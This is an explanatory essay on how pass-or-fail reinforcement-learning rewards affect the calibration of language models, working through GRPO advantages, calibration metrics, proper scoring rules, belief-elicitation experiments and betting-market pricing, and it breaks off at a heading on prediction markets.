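# How pass-or-fail rewards shape calibration and risk-taking in reinforcement-trained models

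## Pass-or-fail training, and how a model's confidence is measured

Large language models learn first by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives the model problems, scores its answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check an answer, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Many researchers worry that this pass-or-fail reward makes models overconfident and teaches them to guess when they should admit they don't know. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

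Suppose a model is asked twice for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. In its first response, it works out the answer: 7 leaves a remainder of 2, 2^4 = 16 leaves a remainder of 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the remainder is 1. In its second response, it makes no progress, notes that the remainder must be between 0 and 4, and guesses 1. The checker looks only at the final answer, so both responses receive a reward of 1. A guess of 3 would receive 0, and so would "I don't know". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) object to this scheme because it doesn't distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses, or wrong answers from abstentions.

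### How the training works

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the method its name: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The team collected about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints a program could verify. For grade-school word problems the checker took the last number in the output and compared it with the answer key. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. (The team picked the 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further.)

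Most of the later studies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. For each question the model writes a whole group of answers; the group had 16 members in the training that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe. A rule compares each final answer with the key, or a compiler runs the submitted code against test cases. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

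Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, n is the size of the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by std has side effects. Aᵢ is the answer's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Other terms limit how much one update can change the model.

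Suppose the model answers the remainder question 16 times and gets it right four times, three times by derivation and once by luck. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the four right answers gets an advantage of +1.73, including the lucky one. Each of the other twelve gets −0.58, whether it is a confident error or an "I don't know". As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) aims to fix. So the learning signal comes from questions the model gets right only some of the time, and on those questions an honest confidence would be somewhere in the middle.

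Pass-or-fail training raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model that Guo and colleagues trained this way, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The reward had only two parts, one for correctness and one for putting the response in the required format. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the correctness part in its simplest form as 1 if correct and zero otherwise.

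A pass-or-fail reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write any reward as a pair of functions of the stated confidence c, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Under pass-or-fail training, f is always 1 and g is always 0, so a model that writes "10% sure" gets the same reward for the same answer as one that writes "certain".

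### Four things that go by the name of confidence

Papers in this field use "confidence" to mean at least four different quantities, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

*Verbalized confidence* is a probability the model writes out, such as "0.9" after its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that collecting it takes only a single response and no access to the model's internals. But Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that the reported probabilities cluster on a few values, so that right and wrong answers end up with the same number. This clustering was present before any reinforcement training, and training did not remove it.

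*Output probability* is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token as it writes. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its measures. Fan and colleagues object that it reflects how likely the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right. "1" and "The remainder is 1" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Length also lowers the product, so a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give only 0.37, even if the argument is sound. Output probability can also overstate confidence. A reasoning model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the final line repeats that answer with a probability near 1. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated confidence they got from the probabilities of answer tokens to this repetition.

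*Agreement* is the share of repeated samples that end in the same answer. If 4 of 16 responses give the answer 1, that answer has a confidence of 0.25. The method requires many samples per question, and if a model makes the same mistake every time, its wrong answer gets a confidence of 1.

A model's *choice to answer or abstain* is another sign of its confidence, but it doesn't give a number. At best, an abstention shows that the model's estimated chance of being right was too low to justify an attempt, a threshold that depends on how heavily errors are penalized. This choice also need not match the stated number, since a model can write "30%" and answer anyway.

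These quantities can diverge because training affects them in different ways. The GRPO update changes output probabilities directly, which also changes agreement, since repeated samples are drawn from those probabilities. Verbalized confidence may get no direct training. In the pass-or-fail run of Damani and colleagues, the training format included only reasoning and an answer, and the researchers first asked for a confidence at evaluation. They compared two confidence measures for this model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Given a right answer and a wrong one at random, the probability of the answer's tokens ranked the right one higher about 72% of the time, while the figure for stated confidence was 50%, no better than chance. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in a GRPO-trained model on mathematics, 75% for output probability against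 53% for stated confidence, although the prompt that asked for a number also changed some of the answers. These models' output probabilities therefore held usable information about their errors, even though their stated confidence held little or none.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that confidence before reasoning and confidence after it estimate different things. Before reasoning, confidence on the remainder question should be 0.25, the model's success rate on it. After reasoning, it should be close to 1 for the response with the derivation and about 0.2 for the blind guess among five values.

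### Scoring ten answers

Whichever kind of confidence a study collects, it needs a way to compare that confidence with whether the answers were correct. The table below lists ten invented answers with a stated confidence for each.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes |
| 4 | 0.9 | no |
| 5 | 0.7 | yes |
| 6 | 0.7 | no |
| 7 | 0.7 | no |
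| 8 | 0.7 | no |
| 9 | 0.3 | yes |
| 10 | 0.3 | no |

Five of the ten are right and the average confidence is 0.70. *Calibration bias* is accuracy minus average confidence, here 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. A negative value means overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the sign and calls the result overconfidence, a measure it takes from psychology. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a model that scores the work of software agents, computes calibration bias separately at each level of confidence.

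*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

At 0.9 the accuracy is 0.75, a gap of 0.15. At 0.7 it is 0.25, a gap of 0.45. At 0.3 it is 0.50, a gap of 0.20. The total is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28. This is larger than the 0.20 of the bias because the model was underconfident in the lowest bin; in the bias that error offsets the others, while in the ECE it adds to them. (Accuracy in a bin of two answers is mostly noise, of course. Real evaluations need far more than ten.)

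ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Positive calibration error*, or PCE, keeps only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Here that drops the lowest bin and leaves 0.24. PCE therefore can't exceed ECE on the same answers and bins. Yet Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.248 and a PCE of 0.362 for the output probabilities of one GRPO-trained model. The two figures can't both follow from the stated formulas on the same data, so their PCE values deserve some caution.

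The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence qᵢ and the outcome aᵢ, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a right answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The average over the ten answers in the table is 0.298. A model that wrote 0.5 beside every answer would have scored better, at 0.25, even though it made no distinction between right and wrong answers. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes.

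They did contain some information, though, which *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 13, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 5, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5)/25 = 0.66. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 72% and 50% from HotpotQA above are AUROC figures.

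Finlay and colleagues explain that a study should report AUROC and the Brier score along with ECE, because a model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though that confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

### How better accuracy can pass for better calibration

Suppose now that the model's stated confidence is 0.95 for all ten answers, and the same five are right. Training then corrects three of the wrong answers without changing any stated confidence.

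| Measure | Varied confidence, 5 right | Always 0.95, 5 right | Always 0.95, 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration bias | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| PCE | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ECE falls by two thirds, from 0.45 to 0.15, although the model has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. Its accuracy rose towards its confidence, which stayed at 0.95. With eight right answers, the always-0.95 model even beats the varied one on every measure except AUROC. Ma and colleagues are aware that ECE can fall trivially in this way and offer PCE as a better gauge of overconfidence, but PCE falls by just as much here. The Brier score also falls, because for a constant confidence it equals p(1 − p) plus the squared bias, where p is the accuracy, and both terms shrink in this example as p rises.

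Damani and colleagues report a real example of this. Pass-or-fail training on HotpotQA raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 39.7% to 63.0%. ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37, and the Brier score also improved, while AUROC slipped from 0.54 to 0.50. After training, 37% of the answers were wrong, and ECE and the Brier score were both 0.37, which is what a model would score if it reported full confidence in every answer. If nearly all of the gap before training was also overconfidence, average confidence started at about 0.93. Confidence would then have risen during training, even though it was already too high, while ECE improved.

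Accuracy and calibration can also vary independently across models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 had the second-best accuracy but an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had only 41% accuracy but was much better calibrated than Gemini 3.

Pass-or-fail training raises two questions. The first is whether a reward that ignores confidence damages calibration in practice, since it could in principle leave confidence unchanged. Answering this requires the change in accuracy as well as the change in expected calibration error (ECE). The second is whether the reward teaches guessing, so that a model that earns nothing for "I don't know" stops writing it and gives an answer such as "1" instead.

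## How a payoff rule shapes the probability that is reported

Forecasters and economists have long wanted to pay people for stating probabilities without tempting them to report probabilities they don't believe, so they have a well-developed theory of how a payoff by itself affects stated confidence.

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment or a penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as *proper* if a forecaster can't do better on average than by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The distinction matters here because a pass-or-fail reward is proper but not strictly proper.

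### Honesty under the Brier score

Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence stated for it. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

E(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Its derivative with respect to q is

E′(q) = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

This is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it. The expected penalty therefore falls until the report reaches p and rises afterwards. The honest report is the only minimum, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Rearranging the expected penalty gives

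E(q) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the loss an honest forecaster incurs, as *U-Calibration* (2023) also notes, and no choice of q can reduce it. The second term is the extra loss from misreporting.

If the penalty is the squared error and an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting 1. Raising the report from 0.7 to 1 cuts the penalty from 0.09 to 0 when the answer is right, but raises it from 0.49 to 1 when the answer is wrong. That increase outweighs the reduction even though wrong answers are less common.

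### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Squaring the gap may look like an arbitrary choice. The more obvious rule is to pay 1 minus the absolute gap between the report and the outcome, which comes to q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this *linear score* as an example of a natural but poor way to pay a meteorologist for a rain forecast. The expected payment is

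pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

The expected payoff is a straight line in q that slopes upwards whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.7, an honest report earns 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.70. The meteorologist therefore does best by reporting 100% whenever rain is more likely than not, and 0% whenever it is less likely.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an odder example. One ball is drawn at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total error of only 1. The second person gets the better linear score, even though their beliefs are absurd, since one of the balls has to be drawn.

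### Why a pass-or-fail reward is flat

The expected value of a pass-or-fail reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The pass-or-fail reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence q. The table compares the three payoffs for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected linear payment | Expected pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
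| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear score and the pass-or-fail reward, shown in the last two columns, create different incentives. When an answer is more likely right than wrong, the expected reward under the linear score rises as the reported probability moves towards 1, so we would expect overconfidence. The pass-or-fail reward is the same whatever probability is reported, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer one report over another. The two columns are easy to confuse, partly because they match in the bottom row, where someone who always reports 1 under the linear score receives the same reward as under the pass-or-fail rule.

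A reward that ignores stated confidence can allow overconfidence to persist or grow. It doesn't correct a model that was overconfident before training, and it doesn't counteract side effects of training that raise the stated probability. In both cases, something other than the payoff causes the overconfidence, and a full explanation must identify it.

Tan and colleagues reach a compatible result, although their presentation could suggest otherwise. They say that a reward has an *overconfidence bias* if overstating confidence by some amount is always penalized less than understating it by the same amount. A pass-or-fail reward penalizes neither error, so it has neither an overconfidence nor an underconfidence bias. They still put it at the far overconfident end of a spectrum of rewards, because it is the limit of a family of rewards that penalize overconfidence less and less. The limit is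 correct, but the penalty for misreporting in either direction shrinks to nothing as the family approaches it. Adding ever smaller amounts of an underconfident reward to the pass-or-fail reward would produce another family with the same limit. Its place on the spectrum is therefore a weak reason to expect overconfidence.

The reward is flat only with respect to the number a model states beside a given answer. It still depends on the answer itself, because a better answer raises p, and on whether the model guesses or abstains, because a guess earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The result also doesn't cover output probabilities, which the training update changes directly.

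### The Brier score as a series of bets

The squared gap can be derived more intuitively from bets on a contract that pays 1 if an answer is right and nothing otherwise, like the contracts traded on prediction markets. A computer draws a price t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and buys the contract at that price on the forecaster's behalf if the stated confidence q is above t. Each purchase is a yes-or-no bet that gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong.

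Averaging over all the prices at which the computer buys gives the forecaster's profit:

If right: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2

If wrong: −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2

The expected profit is pq − q²/2. Its derivative is p − q, so the best report is again q = p.

The trades that a misreport adds or prevents show why. Suppose p is 0.7 and the forecaster reports 0.9. The computer now also buys at prices between 0.7 and 0.9, paying 0.8 on average for a contract worth 0.7. Such prices come up 20% of the time, so the exaggeration costs 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the forecaster reports 0.5 instead, the computer passes up contracts at prices between 0.5 and 0.7, which would have made 0.1 on average, and this also costs 0.02.

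These costs are half of the 0.04 that the same misreports add to the Brier penalty. The reason is that, with the outcome a coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, both profit formulas are cases of

profit = ½ [a − (q − a)²]

The bracket, correctness minus the Brier score, is the reward that Damani and colleagues use in RLCR, their alternative to pass-or-fail training. Including correctness matters when a model chooses its own answers, because the Brier penalty for an honest report, p(1 − p), is zero both for an answer that is certain to be right and for one that is certain to be wrong. The honest bettor's expected profit, p²/2, rises with the chance of being right.

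Randomizing the price makes the bets strictly proper. Levinstein illustrates a fixed price with Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her loss is 4 if she gets wet, 1 if she carries the umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, and 0 if she leaves it at home on a dry day. She should take it if her probability of rain is above 2/5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 lead to the same action and so to the same loss, so a score based on this one decision can't distinguish them and is proper but not strictly proper. If Alice doesn't know which decision she will face, and the threshold could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, any error in her probability might lead her to the wrong choice.

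### The general form and the log score

Nothing requires every price to be equally likely. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of such bets with some weight m(t) on each price. Written as penalties, the mixture is

Penalty if right: ∫_q^1 (1 − t) m(t) dt

Penalty if wrong: ∫_0^q t m(t) dt

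If the weight is positive at essentially every price, the rule is strictly proper. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and other constants only rescale it. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) contains nearly the same calculation. Alice's umbrella decision puts all the weight on a single threshold. A pass-or-fail reward puts no weight on any price, so the reward a model receives in training doesn't depend on the confidence it states.

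A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1, gives the *logarithmic* or *log score*. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.61 for reporting 0.7 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9. It is infinite for reporting 1, because there is a 30% chance of an infinite penalty. When a wrong answer is given with near-certainty, the log penalty still rises substantially with confidence, while the Brier penalty barely changes. Between 0.99 and 0.999 confidence, the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9 and the Brier penalty from 0.98 to just under 1.

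Under any strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe, but two such rules can rank the same forecasters differently. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who forecast the same 21 world events. The volunteer who ranked third on the Brier score ranked last on the log score, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, though ten people is a small sample, and Merkle and Steyvers caution that the rankings may be more stable in larger groups.

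One constructed rule is strictly proper on paper but nearly flat in practice. It puts nearly all its weight on betting prices around 0.25, so always reporting 0.5 earns almost the same score as always reporting 0.85. A proof that a reward is strictly proper therefore does not show how strongly the reward favours honesty, or over what range of confidence.

Levinstein advises picking the rule that fits the decisions one expects to make. A homeowner considering insurance has good reason to care whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, and the log score gives heavy weight to differences between such small probabilities. But the homeowner would act the same whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million, so the log score fits even this decision only approximately.

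There is another way to write the general form, from the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1971, and it makes the flatness result visible at a glance. Let G(p) be the expected payoff of an honest forecaster with belief p. As Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, states it, a proper rule pays

G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if right, and G(q) − qG′(q) if wrong

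where G is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and G′ is its slope. The expected payoff from reporting q with a true belief of p is then G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height at p of the line that touches the curve at q. A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines, so no report can earn more than G(p), the payoff for honesty. The more the curve bends, the more a misreport costs. For a pass-or-fail reward G(p) = p, a straight line, which is its own tangent everywhere. All reports earn the same.

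### Risk aversion and win-or-lose prizes

All of this assumes that forecasters care only about their average payoff, and people often don't. If a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 receives one dollar minus the Brier score, an honest report pays 91 cents if right and 51 cents if wrong. Lowering the report to 0.65 changes those payments to about 88 and 58 cents. The average payment drops by a quarter of a cent, but the gap between the two payments narrows from 40 cents to 30. A risk-averse person may well take that trade. For example, if utility is the square root of money, the best report is about 0.65.

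*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010) removes this distortion by paying in chances of winning instead of money. After the forecaster reports q and the outcome is known, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the Brier penalty is below that number. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

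Since the only possible results are the prize or no prize, it doesn't matter how steeply a person's utility rises with money. Anyone who wants the prize should want the best chance of getting it. That chance is 1 minus the expected Brier penalty. For a person whose belief is 0.7, it is 79% with an honest report, 75% with a report of 0.9 and 70% with a report of 1.

A pass-or-fail reward is also a win-or-lose prize. With p = 0.7, the model wins 70% of the time whether it reports 0.7 or claims certainty, because its stated confidence doesn't affect its chance of winning. An all-or-nothing payoff can still encourage honest reporting if the chance of winning depends appropriately on the stated confidence.

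Hossain and Okui's proof assumes that the forecaster has no other stake in the event and judges the scheme by the overall chance of winning. In their laboratory tests, subjects reported probabilities closer to the true value under the binarized rule than under an ordinary quadratic payment, which pays money according to the Brier score. When subjects reported the mean of a random quantity, the two rules did about equally well.

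### What people do when they see the incentives

Many experimental economists adopted the binarized rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then tested whether people who know the incentives report honestly. In each of ten rounds, University of Pittsburgh undergraduates learned the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%). They first had to report that chance on a slider, with $8 at stake. Because the correct report was on the screen, the researchers could count any other number as false.

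All the students heard that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of the prize. They were in four groups of about 60. The first group saw the exact chance of winning under each urn for every slider position. The second saw the same figures and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The third read a short description, without figures, of how the random draws decided the prize, and the fourth received no further information.

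| What students learned about the incentives | False reports, all chances | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of all reports when the chance wasn't 50%, false and towards the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact winning chances | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact winning chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

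Students who saw exact figures for a payoff designed to reward honesty made more false reports than students who saw no figures, though the gap was smaller for those with a calculator. Another group saw their chances of winning only after each round. Their rate of false reports started at 21.7% and reached 34.2% in the last two rounds, as they learned how the payoff worked.

The small incentive to report honestly suggests why. With a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue by 15 points. One student said they stayed at 50% because it gave "a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

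Risk aversion shouldn't matter under this rule, and the students' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their false reports. With the calculator, false reports were no longer skewed towards the centre, so some students had probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. But false reports were still much more common than in the group that knew nothing more, which suggests that others were hedging on purpose. When Danz and colleagues dropped all mention of beliefs and asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of winning chances, most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

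Copying a number off a screen is an artificial task, so the researchers also reran a well-known study of gender and competition, in which people estimate how they rank against others. When participants weren't shown figures on the incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women of equal performance did. When they were shown the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the urn experiment, because each version had only about 70 people and, judging by the published standard errors, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

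The quadratic payment had the same problem in the urn task, with 39.2% false reports away from 50% among students who saw the incentives and 25.6% among those who didn't. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data and confirms the pull towards the centre, which also holds under additional robustness checks. It has no new subjects, so it supports the original statistics more than it shows that the finding applies to other people.

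There is little reason to expect the same bias in a language model. Reinforcement training doesn't require the model to read a table of payoffs, and the students erred towards 50%, whereas the worry about models is overconfidence. But as with the students, small errors carry only a small penalty. Under the Brier score, a report that is off by 0.1 loses only 0.01 in expected reward. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, an honest report is penalized by 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so a training algorithm has to detect a 0.01 difference in expected reward among individual rewards that differ by 0.40.

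## What betting markets and forecasting contests show about win-or-lose payoffs

Betting markets also have win-or-lose payoffs, and economists have compared the prices of millions of bets with their outcomes. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who buys many such contracts at 70 cents each breaks even if the events happen 70% of the time. If they happened more often, traders could profit by buying, and their purchases would push the price up. This is the usual reason for reading a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability.

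The argument leaves open what the price means when traders disagree. That turns out to depend on how much each of them stakes.

### What one bet reveals

Suppose a trader with $100 believes that an event has a 0.6 chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. Each dollar buys two contracts, which the trader expects to pay $1.20 on average. The hundredth dollar is as good an investment as the first, so a *risk-neutral* trader, who cares only about average wealth, stakes all $100. A risk-neutral trader who puts the chance at 0.99 makes the same bet. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) gives a short proof that such a trader always does best by staking everything, unless belief and price are equal. A bet at one fixed price, like Alice's decision about the umbrella, therefore shows only whether the trader's probability is above or below the price.

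Most people wouldn't bet their savings on a 60% chance. Economists often represent this caution with *logarithmic utility*, which means that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth and that losing everything is infinitely bad. Let b be the trader's belief, x the price and f the share of wealth staked. The expected utility is

b ln(1 + f(1 − x)/x) + (1 − b) ln(1 − f)

and it is highest at

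f = (b − x)/(1 − x)

a formula that Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, derives in a slightly different form. At a price of 0.5, a trader who believes 0.6 stakes 20% of their wealth and one who believes 0.99 stakes 98%. The contract still pays all or nothing, but the size of the stake now reveals the belief.

### The price when every trader goes all in

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price that results if all traders are risk-neutral. In the simplest version each of them has $1. Let s be the share of traders whose belief is above the price x. They spend their dollar on "yes" contracts and get 1/x each. The others buy "no" contracts, which cost 1 − x, and get 1/(1 − x) each. Every "yes" contract needs a "no" contract on the other side, so

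s/x = (1 − s)/(1 − x)

which simplifies to s = x. The price equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it.

Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The share of traders above a price x is (1 − x)/0.4, and setting this equal to x gives x = 1/1.4, or about 0.71, which is below the average belief of 0.8. Everyone thinks the event will probably happen, but the 29% of traders with beliefs below 0.71 find the contract too expensive and bet against it. Their bets have a large effect on the price because a dollar buys 3.5 "no" contracts but only 1.4 "yes" contracts.

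The gap between the price and the average belief can be much larger. Manski shows that a price of x is compatible with any average belief between x² and 2x − x². The upper limit applies when everyone who bets "yes" is nearly certain and everyone who bets "no" has a belief just under the price. At a price of 0.5, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and at 0.9 it could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99. Learning from the price doesn't help if traders move their beliefs only part of the way towards it, because they stay on the same side of the price and make the same bets.

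With logarithmic utility, the formula for f implies that a trader buys a number of contracts proportional to b − x, where a negative number means "no" contracts. If traders have equal wealth, purchases on the two sides balance when x is the average belief, because the differences then sum to zero. The traders with beliefs from 0.6 to 1 would therefore produce a price of 0.80 instead of 0.71. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) give this result as a reply to Manski in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. They also tried other attitudes to risk and found that traders less cautious than the logarithm implies pull the price towards 0.5, while more cautious traders push it towards 0 or 1. When beliefs varied over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief, with larger gaps in the risk-neutral case.

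Wolfers and Zitzewitz also applied their models to the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought Bush was more likely to win. Every combination of beliefs and risk attitudes they fitted to those two numbers implied an average belief close to the price. This is an easy case, though, because the models differ least at prices near 50 cents.

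A win-or-lose contract on the likely outcome can be priced too low even if traders' beliefs are right on average. Manski notes that the economist Mukhtar Ali derived the same equation for horse races in 1977 and suggested that it explained a well-known anomaly in racetrack odds.

### Favourites and longshots at the racetrack

The *favourite-longshot bias* is an anomaly in betting markets in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones, so people who back longshots lose more than people who back favourites. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) studied it with records of all 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at random lost 23% of the money staked, much of which was the track's cut. Backing the favourite in every race lost only 5.5%. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer, where a winning dollar earns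 at least $100, lost about 61%.

Economists have two broad explanations for why people bet on longshots despite the poor returns. Bettors may like risk and pay for the chance of a big win, or they may think that longshots win more often than they do. Returns on win bets alone can't show which explanation is right, because both can fit any pattern of returns. Suppose that bets at 100/1 lose 61% of the money staked on average. Those horses win about once in 259 races, while a bettor needs one win in 101 to break even. Bettors may believe the chance is 1 in 101, or they may know it is 1 in 259 and value a $100 win on a $1 bet enough to bet anyway.

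Snowberg and Wolfers used bets on combinations of horses to test whether misjudgement or love of risk causes the bias. One such bet, the *exacta*, names the first two horses in order. Ordinary bets on horses with odds between 4/1 and 9/1 all lose about 18%, so bettors seem to misjudge these horses to a similar degree. If misjudgement causes the bias, an exacta with a 4/1 horse first and a 9/1 horse second should return about as much as the reverse order. If love of risk causes it, the exacta with the 9/1 horse first should return less, because it has longer odds and bettors would pay extra for them.

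The researchers estimated both models from ordinary win bets and then used them to predict the prices of the combinations.

| Bet | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misperception | Bets where misperception was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misperception model did better in each comparison, by a small margin for quinellas and a large one for trifectas. A stricter test used the relative prices of exactas and quinellas to predict which of the top two finishers had come first. Over 60,288 races, the misperception model's predictions correlated positively with the results, while the risk-love model's correlated negatively.

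In the successful model, bettors misjudge each step of a combination separately and multiply the results. If they instead misjudged the chance of the whole combination, prices would be the same as if they loved risk, and the data don't support that either. Snowberg and Wolfers also put the explanation of Ali and Manski among those that fit less well, because it too ties the bias to the overall odds of a bet. So all-in staking is probably not the main cause of the bias at the racetrack. But an average error of 28% is still large, and neither model fitted well at long odds.

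### The same bias on prediction markets

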